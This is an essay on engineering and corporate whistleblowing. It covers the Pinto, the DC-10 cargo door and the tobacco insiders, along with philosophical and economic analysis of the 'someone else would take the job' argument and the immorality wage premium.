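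Scripts explain the reports he filed much better than they explain his second vote. By the time of that vote, the office had the crash data and had met to discuss it. The comparison with rival cars was a familiar excuse, because whether to recall the Pinto depended on how many lives a repair would save and what it would cost, not on whether other companies also sold dangerous cars. Ford's lawyers had forbidden staff to use the word "problem" in public and made them write "condition" instead. It seems that routine kept the question from arising for months, and that the office already had habits for dismissing it when it did arise.

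Gioia's plan to change Ford from within had failed without his noticing. He doubted that codes of ethics would have helped, because they are too general to become part of anyone's script for a particular job. He had more hope for training in which people rehearse a familiar sequence of decisions and are then interrupted, so that they learn to stop and think at that point.

### Dan Applegate's memo

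Airliners pressurise both the passenger cabin and the cargo hold, so the air pushes equally on both sides of the cabin floor and the floor can be fairly light. If a cargo door comes off in flight, the hold loses its air and the pressure in the cabin pushes the floor down. On the DC-10, the cables that controlled the tail ran through that floor.

On 12 June 1972 the rear cargo door came off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the floor collapsed and damaged some of the control cables, but the crew landed by varying engine thrust, and all 67 people on board survived. A baggage handler had forced the door shut, so it looked locked even though its latches had not fully engaged.

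Two weeks later Dan Applegate, Convair's director of product engineering, wrote a memo to J.B. Hurt, who managed its DC-10 support programme. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009) describes the memo, in which Applegate pointed out that a door had already blown off in a 1970 ground test and that the floor had collapsed. He called the proposed repairs "Bandaid fixes" and said the floor needed vents, because a bomb or a collision could also let the air out of the hold. He thought cargo doors would inevitably come open during the next twenty years and wrote, in a passage quoted in MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*, "I would expect this to usually result in the loss" of the plane. He urged Convair to raise the matter with McDonnell Douglas, which designed and sold the DC-10.

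Applegate also wrote that he was increasingly worried about Convair's legal liability. He may have thought that his managers would care more about this than about the passengers' safety, but the argument did not persuade them.

The memo went up to Convair's senior management and no further. Fielder's *DC-10 Case* attributes this to a "reliance clause" in the contract, which required Convair to object to the design philosophy at the design stage or pay for later changes itself. By then, McDonnell Douglas was already delivering the aircraft. Design News reports instead that the managers thought McDonnell Douglas surely knew about the problems already. Both explanations could be true. McDonnell Douglas certainly knew that the doors had failed, but Convair's managers could have phoned to find out whether it shared Applegate's view of the repairs, and the contract gave them a reason not to.

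Federal officials also knew about the danger. Four days before Applegate wrote his memo, the US accident investigation board, the NTSB, adopted *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972), which called for a door that could not appear locked unless the pins were fully engaged, and for some way to protect the floor if the hold lost pressure. Staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had begun drafting an order that would have forced airlines to modify the door. But the head of the FAA and the president of McDonnell Douglas's aircraft division made a "gentleman's agreement" that the company would send airlines service bulletins, which were not compulsory. Fielder explains that a public order would have helped Lockheed, the company's main rival.

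One bulletin specified a one-inch window through which a baggage handler could check the locking pins. Another specified a metal plate to stop the handler from forcing the door shut. According to the FAA's history of the accident, McDonnell Douglas's records indicated that it had fitted the plate to an aircraft it sold to Turkish Airlines, but it hadn't. On 3 March 1974 a handler in Paris closed that aircraft's door without difficulty, and nobody looked through the window. About ten minutes after take-off the door came off and the floor collapsed, and all 346 people on board died.

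Unlike Gioia, Applegate saw the danger clearly and said so, but his managers treated it as a question of who would pay. Elsewhere, responsibility was so divided that many people needed no excuse. The inspector who signed for the missing plate may simply have made a mistake. The handler, who could read neither French nor English, had never learned what the window was for. Bandura described people spreading responsibility across a group to avoid blame, but here contracts and regulations had divided it before anyone had a reason to feel guilty.

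### May an engineer go public, and when must he?

Applegate never took his warning outside Convair, and his memo became public only in the lawsuits after the crash. In 1972 few people would have expected him to do more. That year Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, and two colleagues published *Whistle Blowing*, the report of a conference on professional responsibility. Scientific American's *When Engineers Become Whistleblowers* describes the conference as a turning point, after which several laws began to protect government employees who reported violations.

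Professional societies were more cautious. In the early 1980s the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered the case of an engineer whose employer had put him on probation for insisting that it hold its subcontractors to their specifications on defence work. The board decided that he had an ethical right, but no obligation, to report his concerns. The dispute was about wasted public money, and the society's code was stricter where the public was in danger.

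The philosopher Richard De George proposed a general rule in an article about the Pinto. *DeGeorge's Conditions*, a university teaching page by Lee, quotes it in full. Under his rule, engineers may go public about a product's safety if it will do serious and considerable harm, they have told their superiors, and they have exhausted every channel inside the company, up to the board of directors. They are obligated to do so only if they also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

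On a strict reading, this rule did not even permit Applegate to go public. The harm was serious and he had told his superior, but he doesn't seem to have gone to the board. If he had, a duty to go public would have depended on whether publicity would prevent a crash, since the ground test and the Windsor accident would probably have convinced an impartial observer of the danger. The FAA and McDonnell Douglas had gone to some trouble to avoid publicity, which suggests it might have worked, but Applegate could hardly have had strong evidence of this beforehand.

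The last condition protects people from having to ruin themselves for nothing, but it sets the bar too high even for someone who cares only about preventing harm. If going public had a 5 percent chance of saving a DC-10 with 346 people on board, it would save about 17 lives on average, which seems worth losing a career. Going to the board first is also risky, because it identifies the employee to the people best able to punish them. NSPE's *Whistleblowing* warns that employees' faith in top management is sometimes naive.

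Michael Davis, another philosopher, thought the standard theory was wrong about where the duty comes from. He wrote in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* that "a flood of exceptions" seemed to swamp the theory. One problem is that many admired whistleblowers had no prospect of preventing the harm. All seven astronauts on the space shuttle *Challenger* were already dead when Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had argued against launching it in January 1986, told investigators what had happened. Davis argued that people in Boisjoly's position have a duty to speak out to avoid being complicit. Roughly, he thought employees must reveal what they know if they have good reason to believe that their organisation is doing serious wrong and that their work will contribute to it if they stay silent.

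On Davis's view, Applegate probably had a duty to go public once his managers had decided to say nothing. Convair had built the doors, he was in charge of its product engineering, and he expected the doors to bring down aircraft. The duty wouldn't depend on whether anyone was likely to listen. The managers were withholding his judgement that the repairs were inadequate, which counts against the defence that staying silent was no serious wrong because the aircraft's manufacturer already knew about the fault.

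Complicity can't be the whole explanation, though. If an engineer at Lockheed had spotted the DC-10's fault, surely he should have told someone, even though he had no part in making the plane. People probably have both a duty to prevent deaths when they can do so without unreasonable sacrifice and a duty to stop contributing to them. Neither duty would have helped Gioia much while he was at Ford, because he didn't see anything to report.

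### What happens to employees who expose fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied alleged frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits and removed those that courts had dismissed or companies had settled cheaply, which left 216 cases. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought the fraud to light. By this test, Sherron Watkins doesn't count as the Enron whistleblower, because the *Wall Street Journal* brought the fraud to light first.

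Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the US Securities and Exchange Commission. That 17 percent represents 27 cases, so it must be a share of fewer than the full 216 cases. The count may also omit employees who secretly tipped off a journalist.

More than a third of these employees concealed their identity. Of those whose names became known, 82 percent (about 14 of 17) said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. Many said they wouldn't speak out again. But these are the employees' own allegations, and some may have spoken out because they had already lost their jobs. The sample also leaves out anyone who complained internally and got the problem fixed, because there would have been no scandal to study.

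The figures for auditors are more convincing because they include a comparison. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 percent when someone else exposed it. Journalists who broke such stories tended to get better jobs, presumably because the companies they exposed weren't paying them.

Money seems to make employees more willing to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, Americans who report fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. These rewards are most relevant in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 percent in other industries. Three whistleblowers whose cases had settled received an average of $46.7 million. The gap persisted when the researchers controlled for some of the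 many other differences between healthcare and other industries. They also found a smaller share of frivolous lawsuits in healthcare, so the rewards don't seem to have led to many false accusations.

By contrast, they found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002 had made employees more likely to come forward, although their data ended only two years later. In 2010 Congress added rewards for reporting securities fraud, and in 2015 it did the same for car industry employees who report serious safety defects. The first car safety award, more than $24 million, went in 2021 to Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer who had reported engine faults at Hyundai and been fired by the company.

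## The argument that someone else would take the job, 1973 to 2025

People who warn about a dangerous product can hope that somebody will fix it, but those who refuse to work on it may doubt that refusing changes anything, because their employer can hire someone else. The product then comes out anyway, and the replacement may be less careful than they would have been. This argument may be the best defence for someone in a harmful industry, because it holds even if the critics are right about the product. Staff at AI companies apply it to whole firms when they argue that a less careful company would develop the technology first.

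### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the argument its best-known example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he knows that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

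Williams thought utilitarians, who judge actions by the total good and harm that result, would find it obvious that George should accept the job. His family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. They hold George as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, so if he refuses, the rival's extra progress counts against him. Williams objected that this leaves out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does".

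Williams's main concern was integrity. People build their lives around certain commitments, and opposing chemical weapons may be one of George's. A utilitarian treats that commitment as one satisfaction among many, and tells George to set it aside because a stranger with the opposite aims wants the same job. Williams thought it absurd to ask this of anyone. George would feel bad about taking the job, but Williams's argument doesn't depend on sparing him those feelings. They express his belief that the work is wrong, and how unpleasant they are doesn't show whether that belief is true.

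Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs consequences. In his other example, soldiers are about to kill twenty captives but will spare nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim and wrong about George, but he only hinted at why. One hint was that the captives are real people standing in front of Jim, while George's victims are hypothetical or far away. He also remarked that the captives have no interest in Jim's integrity. But the people whom the rival's faster research might kill have no interest in George's integrity either. If George could meet them, his case would look much more like Jim's.

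### Glover's reply

Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, replied in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation). He also discussed a scientist who takes a job in chemical weapons. He observed that if "someone else will do it" is a good excuse, it's hard to think of anything it wouldn't excuse, because somebody will always apply to be a hired killer or a torturer. Yet he thought that anyone who judges actions by their consequences would find the argument hard to refute.

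Accurately described, the scientist is taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If everyone in that position did the same, the outcome would be no worse, so asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help the case against taking the job.

Glover thought the side effects gave better reasons to refuse the job. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job intending to work as slowly as he can get away with has to deceive people every day, and may find it hard to keep deception out of the rest of his life. He may also come to despise himself, which would make it harder to behave well in general.

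These effects usually count against taking the job, but Glover admitted that they don't always. He imagined an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work. George's situation is very similar, so on Glover's view George might be right to accept.

Glover was much less patient with people who say that their contribution is too small to matter. He imagined 100 bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. On the next raid they have scruples, so each takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers all go hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, as before. By the same reasoning, an engineer on one of forty teams can't treat the team's share of the harm as zero.

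He agreed with Williams that we often admire people who refuse to take part in something wrong, but denied that our admiration makes their refusal right. If Jim said he simply couldn't bring himself to shoot, we would recognise a good trait that was too strong in him. Likewise, someone can admire George for turning down the laboratory job and still think that he made the world slightly more dangerous.

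Glover also considered whether the general public could be trusted with such reasoning. He was fairly optimistic, and mentioned an anti-litter poster on which every falling piece of paper thinks that it makes no difference by itself. Careers seem a harder test than litter, because people have much more to gain from misjudging the effect of taking a well-paid job than from misjudging the effect of dropping a wrapper.

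### MacAskill's defence of controversial careers

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill took the argument further in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), arguing that people who want to help others should often take a lucrative but "morally controversial" job and give much of their pay to charity. His examples included careers in petrochemicals, the arms industry and some kinds of finance. He excluded "reprehensible" careers, such as those of hit men and child traffickers.

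Suppose a graduate called Sophie can become an engineer at a petrochemical company. More people want these jobs than can have them, so if she refuses, someone else will do the work and the company will emit about as much carbon dioxide. If she accepts, she makes nobody worse off, and her donations make some people better off. She might also reduce emissions a little, because she cares about them more than the usual applicant does. MacAskill thought the people whom climate change will hurt most would all want her to take the job.

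The argument is harder to make when a replacement would harm different people, as a financial trader's replacement would by making different trades. MacAskill compared the trader to someone who diverts a runaway train towards one person to save five. The trader doesn't intend the harm, and she reduces it if she avoids the most damaging trades. That would give her a reason to take the job even if it paid no better than a harmless one.

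His historical example was Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have.

MacAskill accepted that Williams was right about George, but thought most graduates were in a different position. Many have no deep commitment against oil or finance. Others oppose oil companies because they care about the climate, and he argued that if joining one would help the climate, those who refuse have misunderstood what their commitment requires. He cited Friedrich Engels, who hated his job at a capitalist firm but used the pay to support Karl Marx.

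This defence suits some industries better than others. MacAskill listed arms companies among his controversial employers, but he worked through the cases of oil and trading, where the harm is a by-product. Napalm is meant to burn people, so its makers can't call the burning a side effect. They have to argue that someone else would make it or that it does more good than harm. Schindler is also an unusual model for an employee, because he ran the factories himself and could name the people he saved.

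MacAskill acknowledged that people who take these jobs in order to donate might burn out or adopt their colleagues' values. He suggested that they announce their plans publicly or bind themselves legally to donate. Those commitments might keep them donating, but wouldn't stop their colleagues from influencing how they judge the work. Gusterson, for example, stopped having nightmares about nuclear war after years among weapons designers.

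A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre raises another objection. It quotes Allen, a Wall Street veteran of more than thirty years, who says the people who turned mortgages into securities would have to give away "more than they have ever made" to undo the harm they caused. MacAskill could reply that no single banker could have prevented all that harm by staying away. But a banker who stayed away might have prevented some of it, and economics can be used to estimate how much.

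### What one refusal changes

Suppose 1,000 people do the same kind of work and one refuses to continue. Employers have to offer slightly higher pay to fill the gap. The higher pay attracts other workers, but it also leads employers to create slightly fewer jobs.

Two numbers determine how much of the gap gets filled. The elasticity of demand, *d*, is the percentage by which employers cut jobs when pay rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of supply, *s*, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows. If pay rises by *x* percent, employers cut 10*dx* of the 1,000 jobs and 10*sx* new people come forward. Pay stops rising when these two together make up for the missing person:

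10*dx* + 10*sx* = 1.

The number of jobs lost is therefore

10*dx* = *d* / (*d* + *s*).

If *d* is 0.5 and *s* is 1.5, one refusal removes 0.5/2, or a quarter of a job, so on average four refusals reduce the industry's workforce by one.

This calculation assumes that pay adjusts until the number of willing workers matches the number of jobs. But MacAskill's petrochemical company has more applicants willing to work at its current pay than it needs. If one refuses, the company can hire another without raising its offer, so the refusal may change almost nothing.

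Suppose that the replacement would do 100 units of harm and a more careful person would do 80. If the careful person refuses the job, replacement hiring makes up three-quarters of the lost work, so the expected harm is 75 units. Refusing is slightly better, even though the replacement would do more harm in the job. Ignoring pay and side effects, taking the job reduces harm only if the careful person would do more than 25 percent less harm than the replacement. In general, this threshold is the same fraction as before, *d*/(*d* + *s*).

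Scarce specialists face a much higher bar. If training takes years, a pay rise brings in few new people and *s* might be only 0.1. With *d* still at 0.5, a refusal then removes 83 percent of a job, so the specialist would have to do 83 percent less harm than the replacement. Fritz Haber was probably much harder to replace than the young chemists he recruited.

80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) argues that someone who is unusually good at the work is also harder to replace with an equal. The career advice charity, which MacAskill co-founded, had promoted the replaceability argument but now warned readers against relying on it without detailed analysis. It suggested asking potential employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you. The question is useful for an engineer who believes both that the company could easily find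 someone else and that nobody else would do the job nearly as well. These beliefs are consistent only if the engineer is unusually good at making the product less harmful.

The replacement usually leaves another job, which someone else then has to fill. Todd (2012), in *The Replaceability Issue in the Ethics of Career Choice*, called this the "Iteration Effect". If the person who replaces George comes from a cancer laboratory, his refusal may slow cancer research. If the replacement comes from another weapons laboratory, George's refusal reduces some of the harm done there, even though his own post is filled.

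### Extra pay for work that seems wrong

If enough people refuse a kind of work, employers have to pay more for it. Adam Smith suggested in 1776 that actors and opera singers earned so much partly because the public thought their work disreputable. The extra pay employers must offer for work people consider immoral is now called the immorality premium.

In 1996 the economist Robert Frank published a survey in which Cornell students chose between pairs of similar jobs. Most preferred writing advertisements for the American Cancer Society to writing them for Camel cigarettes at the same pay, and the typical student wanted about $15,000 a year more to switch. The jobs were imaginary, so students lost no money by acting on principle, but there is some evidence from actual pay. In *Social stigma and executive compensation* (2018), Novak and Bilinski found that executives in alcohol, gambling and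 tobacco earned more than similar executives elsewhere. They attributed this to the stigma, though it's hard to rule out other differences between the industries.

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, a working paper that the *Review of Economics and Statistics* has since published, combined pay records with experiments. In their model, a person accepts a job if

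*w* − *c* − *θI* ≥ *u*.

Here *w* is the wage, *c* is the effort the job takes, *I* is how immoral people consider it, *θ* is how much this person minds doing immoral work, and *u* is the value of their best alternative. Suppose that *c* and *u* add up to 50 and *I* is 10. Someone with *θ* of 0 will work for 50, someone with *θ* of 1 for 60, and someone with *θ* of 3 for 80. An employer who needs the first two has to offer 60, which is too little for the third.

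So the job pays a premium, and the people who mind it least end up doing it, which economists call sorting. Because other people's scruples push the wage up, a person who doesn't mind the job at all is paid 10 more than they would have accepted.

Schneider and colleagues looked for the premium in real wages by asking people in Switzerland how immoral various industries were and comparing the ratings with pay from 2010 to 2016. They controlled for workers' age, experience and managerial duties, among other things. In their first set of 20 industries, pay was 14.8 percent higher for each standard deviation of perceived immorality. They had chosen those industries themselves, so they repeated the analysis with 50 chosen by research assistants who didn't know the hypothesis. The premium fell to 7.4 percent using students' ratings and 9.1 percent using ratings from a broadly representative sample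 of 303 people.

The lower figures are probably more reliable, but even they may partly reflect factors other than morality. Credit companies, for example, ranked among the more immoral employers, and finance may pay well for other reasons.

### The Zurich experiments

Experiments can vary the morality of the work while holding everything else constant. In 2017 Schneider and colleagues recruited 240 people for their first study. Each participant began with a game in which they reported a die roll. Reporting a higher number earned more money, but a lie could mislead another player and cost UNICEF the price of treating one child for malaria. The researchers classed the 66 people who lied only in their own favour as less concerned with morality than the other 174.

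Participants then competed in groups of six, over 15 rounds, for work advising strangers. Each stranger had to choose one of ten options. Nine gave the stranger a franc and paid for a child's malaria treatment, while the tenth gave the stranger nothing and took a treatment away. In some groups the job was to recommend a good option, and in others it was to recommend the bad one and assure the stranger in writing that it would save the most children. Participants saw a photograph of each person in their group alongside a record of the work that person had done.

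Almost everyone was willing to do the honest job. When the job was dishonest, the liars offered to do it 91 percent of the time and the others 62 percent. More than a fifth of the others never offered. Dishonest work paid about 2.6 francs more than honest work on average. The gap widened over the rounds, although people who stayed out could see other people collecting the money. Their refusals also reduced the amount of dishonest advice. Employers filled fewer than four dishonest jobs per round, about 1.2 fewer than in the honest groups.

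Those who refused may therefore have been trying to protect the children. The second study, with 354 people in 2023, removed that reason by fixing the number of harmful jobs at four. Computer-simulated workers did any that people wouldn't do for less than 15 francs. In the terms of the earlier calculation, *d* was zero, so refusing couldn't reduce the amount of harmful work.

This time the harmful job involved guns. Workers had to select the false statement that gun violence was an uncommon cause of death among American children, which the researchers would then show to people in the United States. They also moved money from a donation to Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns against gun violence, to a donation to the National Rifle Association (NRA), which opposes gun controls. They normally moved 0.60 francs, but could pay 0.20 francs of their own to move only 0.40. The simulated workers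 never paid to move less.

The experiment was in effect George's dilemma without the sick husband and the small children. Someone who cared only about the outcome should have been as keen to take the harmful job as a matching job that moved money from the NRA to Everytown, because both could improve the outcome by the same amount for the same 0.20 francs.

The more morally concerned participants still avoided the harmful job more than the others did. They asked for it 79 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the others, and wanted more money for it. They were 21.5 percentage points less likely to get it in any given round. In the beneficial and neutral versions of the job, the two groups behaved similarly. The harmful job paid about half a franc more than the other two. One participant chose to leave the session and give up substantial earnings, despite knowing that this wouldn't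 change the final donations.

Many people evidently share George's reluctance to do the work themselves, even when refusing prevents nothing and gives up a chance to reduce the harm. Schneider and colleagues suggest that this reluctance may come from concern about how they look to others or to themselves. Williams would have called at least some of it integrity, and the experiment's results fit both explanations.

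Workers paid to reduce the harm in about 34 percent of harmful jobs, while those in beneficial jobs paid to increase the benefit 17 percent of the time. The researchers had expected the harmful job to attract people who wouldn't pay to soften its effects. Across both versions, the more concerned workers chose the costly moral option 40 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the less concerned. Some workers in harmful jobs may have been easing their consciences. Higher pay may also have made generosity more affordable, since the gap between harmful and beneficial jobs shrank to about 10 percentage points and lost statistical significance after the researchers accounted for wages.

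These were mostly small decisions by students, but several days before the first study, its participants had also answered a survey about real careers. They rated their willingness to work in 20 industries and for 26 well-known organisations before seeing any question about morality. Those who later lied in the die game were more willing to work for employers that other people considered immoral. This suggests that behaviour in the game is relevant to career choices, although the survey measured what the students said they would do, not where they ended up working.

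### Better me than someone worse?

Sorting strengthens this argument in one way. If the people who most object to harmful work avoid it, whoever replaces a conscientious engineer will probably care less about the harm.

But doing less harm than the replacement may not be enough to justify taking the job. In the second study, a worker who took the ordinary option shifted the balance between the two donations by 1.20 francs, and one who paid to reduce the harm shifted it by 0.80. At the rates of 40 and 16 percent, the more concerned workers would do only about 8 percent less harm per job than the others. That is enough if refusing can't reduce the number of jobs. If a refusal removes a quarter of a job, however, a worker would have to do at least 25 percent less harm than the replacement. Someone who paid to reduce the harm every time would do about 30 percent less. The exact percentages depend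 on sums the researchers chose.

The workers in Zurich also had a freedom that many employees lack, because nobody could stop them from reducing the harm for a fixed price. Dan Applegate was probably more careful than most people who could have held his post at Convair, but his managers didn't pass on his warning. Victor DeNoble joined Philip Morris hoping to make a cigarette that was less harmful to the heart, and the company closed his laboratory. Anyone relying on this argument needs to know what they would be allowed to do differently, as well as what they would want to do.

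Someone who wants a harmful job to reduce the harm should be willing to do it for ordinary wages or less. Schneider and colleagues point out that enough people like this would push the immorality premium down, perhaps below zero. In their experiment the premium persisted, even though reducing harm was easy and refusing achieved nothing. Few people seem to choose harmful work because someone worse would otherwise do it, though people may well find the argument persuasive once they have the job.

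## What the tobacco whistleblowers changed, 1994 to 2006

At the start of 1994, American cigarette companies had never paid damages to a smoker, despite more than 1,000 lawsuits over forty years. By the end of 1998, they had agreed to pay the states more than $200 billion and to publish tens of millions of pages from their files. Three former insiders helped bring this about: Victor DeNoble, whose laboratory Philip Morris had closed; Merrell Williams, a paralegal; and Jeffrey Wigand, who had run research at Brown & Williamson. All three had lost their jobs in or around the industry before they went public.

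### Seven executives and one withdrawn paper

The industry was in trouble before any of the whistleblowers spoke. In February 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it might regulate cigarettes as a drug, and ABC News reported that companies were manipulating nicotine to keep smokers addicted. Philip Morris sued ABC for $10 billion. In March the head of the FDA, David Kessler, described the companies' patents for controlling nicotine to a House subcommittee. Its chairman, the California Democrat Henry Waxman, had been holding hearings on smoking since 1982.

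The tobacco executives had declined to appear alongside Kessler, so Waxman invited them to a separate hearing. Waxman's aide Phil Barnett recalled on the Levin Center podcast *Oversight Matters* (2022) that there would be an empty chair for anyone who refused. All seven came on 14 April. Barnett's team expected them to deny that nicotine was addictive, because admitting it would have undercut their claim that smokers chose freely.

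William Campbell, the president of Philip Morris USA, made the fullest case, according to the transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*. He said that more than 40 million Americans had quit smoking, most of them without help, and that nobody called coffee drinkers drug addicts. He also dismissed DeNoble's paper on rats that pressed a lever for nicotine, which Waxman had released two weeks earlier. He said government-funded research had shown the same thing by 1981. That was a fair point about the science, but it made Philip Morris's conduct harder to explain, because the company had twice got DeNoble to withdraw the paper.

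When a congressman asked the executives one by one whether nicotine was addictive, most answered only that they "believed" it was not, and a statement about one's own belief is difficult to prove false. The Justice Department investigated whether they had lied to Congress but never charged them with perjury.

In 1986 DeNoble risked sending out papers without permission. He later explained in court that he accepted a company holding back research until it had a patent, but not because it disliked the result. His secrecy agreement with Philip Morris still applied in 1994, and he told FDA investigators about it when they contacted him in about February. He met Waxman's staff in March, and according to SourceWatch's *Victor J. DeNoble*, Congress released him from his promise. He testified on 28 April.

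By then speaking out was much less dangerous for him than it would have been in 1984. He worked for a Delaware state agency that had nothing to do with tobacco, and he later made a career of lecturing on addiction, mostly to schoolchildren. Other scientists spoke out after him. Ian Uydess, who had worked at Philip Morris for 11 years, gave the FDA a sworn statement in 1996 that disputed Campbell's testimony on nicotine (Los Angeles Times, 1997).

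### The paralegal's papers

In 1988 a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, hired Merrell Williams at $9 an hour to sort Brown & Williamson's confidential papers for use in lawsuits. Williams had a doctorate in theatre and had been raking leaves for a living. He smoked Brown & Williamson's Kool cigarettes, and what he read horrified him. *Stealing the Truth* (Pringle, 1996) describes how he walked past the guard with documents stuffed into an old back brace, carrying a packet of crisps to explain the rustling. Over four years he copied thousands of pages, including the 1963 memo in which the company's lawyer called nicotine addictive.

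For a long time nobody would take the papers. In 1990 Williams approached a well-known journalist and Richard Daynard, a law professor who opposed the industry. Both thought Brown & Williamson would sue, and Daynard warned him, "You'll go to jail." The firm laid Williams off in 1992, and a year later he had heart surgery, which he blamed on smoking. His lawyer sent a box of the papers back to Brown & Williamson and proposed a settlement worth $2.5 million to Williams and his children. The company instead obtained a court order that barred him from discussing the papers, even with his lawyer.

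In 1994 Williams gave a copy of the papers to Richard Scruggs, a Mississippi lawyer who was preparing to sue the industry. Scruggs and the state's attorney general, Mike Moore, took the papers to Waxman. Other copies reached newspapers and Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Brown & Williamson subpoenaed journalists and Waxman, and sued the university to get the papers back. The courts threw out the subpoenas and ruled for the university, which then put the papers online. Glantz and his colleagues analysed them in a book, *The Cigarette Papers*.

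Scruggs bought Williams a house and a sailing boat and paid him $3,000 a month for more than a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* (2013). Both men denied that this was payment for the papers. Brown & Williamson called Williams a thief who had always hoped to profit, and the proposed settlement suggests that he did want money. But his motives mattered less than a witness's would have, because the papers themselves showed what the company's lawyer had written in 1963.

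The company also complained that he had picked out papers that gave a distorted picture. This was a better objection, since an angry clerk could make almost any large company look bad by choosing the right few thousand pages. Only a much larger release could show whether his selection was fair.

Brown & Williamson eventually dropped its lawsuit against Williams, and prosecutors never charged him. When Pringle met him in 1996, Williams called himself "a professional defendant." He was lonely, depressed and convinced that tobacco company agents were following him.

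### Jeffrey Wigand and the interview CBS held back

Wigand, like DeNoble, had joined a tobacco company to make cigarettes safer. Brown & Williamson hired him in 1989, later dropped the safer-cigarette project, and fired him in March 1993. Some months later it sued him for telling a colleague about his severance terms and tried to take away his medical benefits. According to Frontline's *Jeffrey Wigand*, he reluctantly settled and signed a lifelong confidentiality agreement.

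In April 1994 Jeffrey Wigand watched Thomas Sandefur, his former boss, tell Congress that nicotine was not addictive. The testimony convinced him to start working with the FDA, and by the end of the summer he had helped it obtain thousands of pages of evidence.

He also gave an interview to the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, but in November 1995 CBS decided not to broadcast it. According to a *60 Minutes* transcript in the Congressional Record (1996), managers feared a multibillion-dollar lawsuit for interfering with his confidentiality agreement. The fear was realistic, because ABC had apologised to Philip Morris that August to settle its own case.

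Moore's lawsuit against the industry gave Wigand another way to speak. Lawyers questioned him under oath in Mississippi in late November, although a Kentucky court had ordered him not to disclose what Brown & Williamson called trade secrets. The Mississippi judge sealed the testimony, but *The Wall Street Journal* obtained and published much of it. CBS broadcast the interview only after that, in February 1996.

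Brown & Williamson sued Wigand for breach of contract, theft and fraud. It hired investigators to look into his past and a public relations consultant to offer damaging stories about him to newspapers. The *Journal* checked the accusations and found "scant evidence" for some of them. By June 1997 his marriage had collapsed, and he was teaching science at a high school for $30,000 a year, a tenth of his old salary. The lawsuit ended that month, when tobacco companies and the state attorneys general agreed on a proposed national settlement.

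### The settlements and the racketeering judgment

Moore had sued in May 1994 to recover what Mississippi spent on treating poor people with smoking-related diseases. The industry had always told juries that smokers knew the risks and chose to take them, but the state could reply that its taxpayers had made no such choice. Other states brought similar cases. The national settlement of June 1997 would have cost the companies $368.5 billion over 25 years, but it required a law that Congress never passed, so the states continued their lawsuits.

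| Case | Money | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota settlement, May 1998 | About $6.1 billion to the state over 25 years, and $469 million to the insurer Blue Cross | Public depositories in Minneapolis and Guildford, England, for ten years |
| Settlement with 46 states, November 1998 | About $206 billion over 25 years | Company websites holding the documents, until 2010 |
| Federal racketeering judgment, August 2006 | No damages | Public access extended to 2021 |

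Minnesota's lawyers did most of the work of getting the documents released. They spent more than three years demanding files, and the United States filed a brief supporting their release to the public. The companies fought hardest over about 39,000 documents that they said were confidential communications with their lawyers. The courts ordered them to hand these over in April 1998, and the companies settled a month later, just before the jury was due to deliberate. About 33 million pages were then put on the internet under a separate settlement in November.

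In the federal case, Judge Gladys Kessler (no relation to the FDA's head) found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public, in violation of a law written mainly to fight organised crime. DeNoble was one of the government's witnesses. The government had wanted the companies to give up $280 billion of past profits, but an appeals court ruled that the law did not allow this. Judge Kessler banned words such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish statements correcting what they had told the public. The companies appealed, and the first statements appeared in November 2017, eleven years after the judgment.

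### What would have come out anyway

Williams copied roughly 4,000 pages, about one in every 8,000 that the companies later had to publish. Lawyers could have found most of the same papers without him. Scruggs was already preparing his case when he met Williams, and both the FDA's inquiry and Waxman's hearings began without any of the three men. Earlier lawsuits had also revealed important documents, including Helmut Wakeham's 1961 memo on carcinogens in smoke.

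But those earlier lawsuits had failed, often because the smokers ran out of money. In 1988 a New Jersey jury awarded $400,000 in the case of a woman who had died of lung cancer, but the company appealed and her family couldn't afford to continue. The states that sued in the 1990s could afford to keep going. Their lawsuits were probably the most important change of the decade, and whistleblowers didn't cause them.

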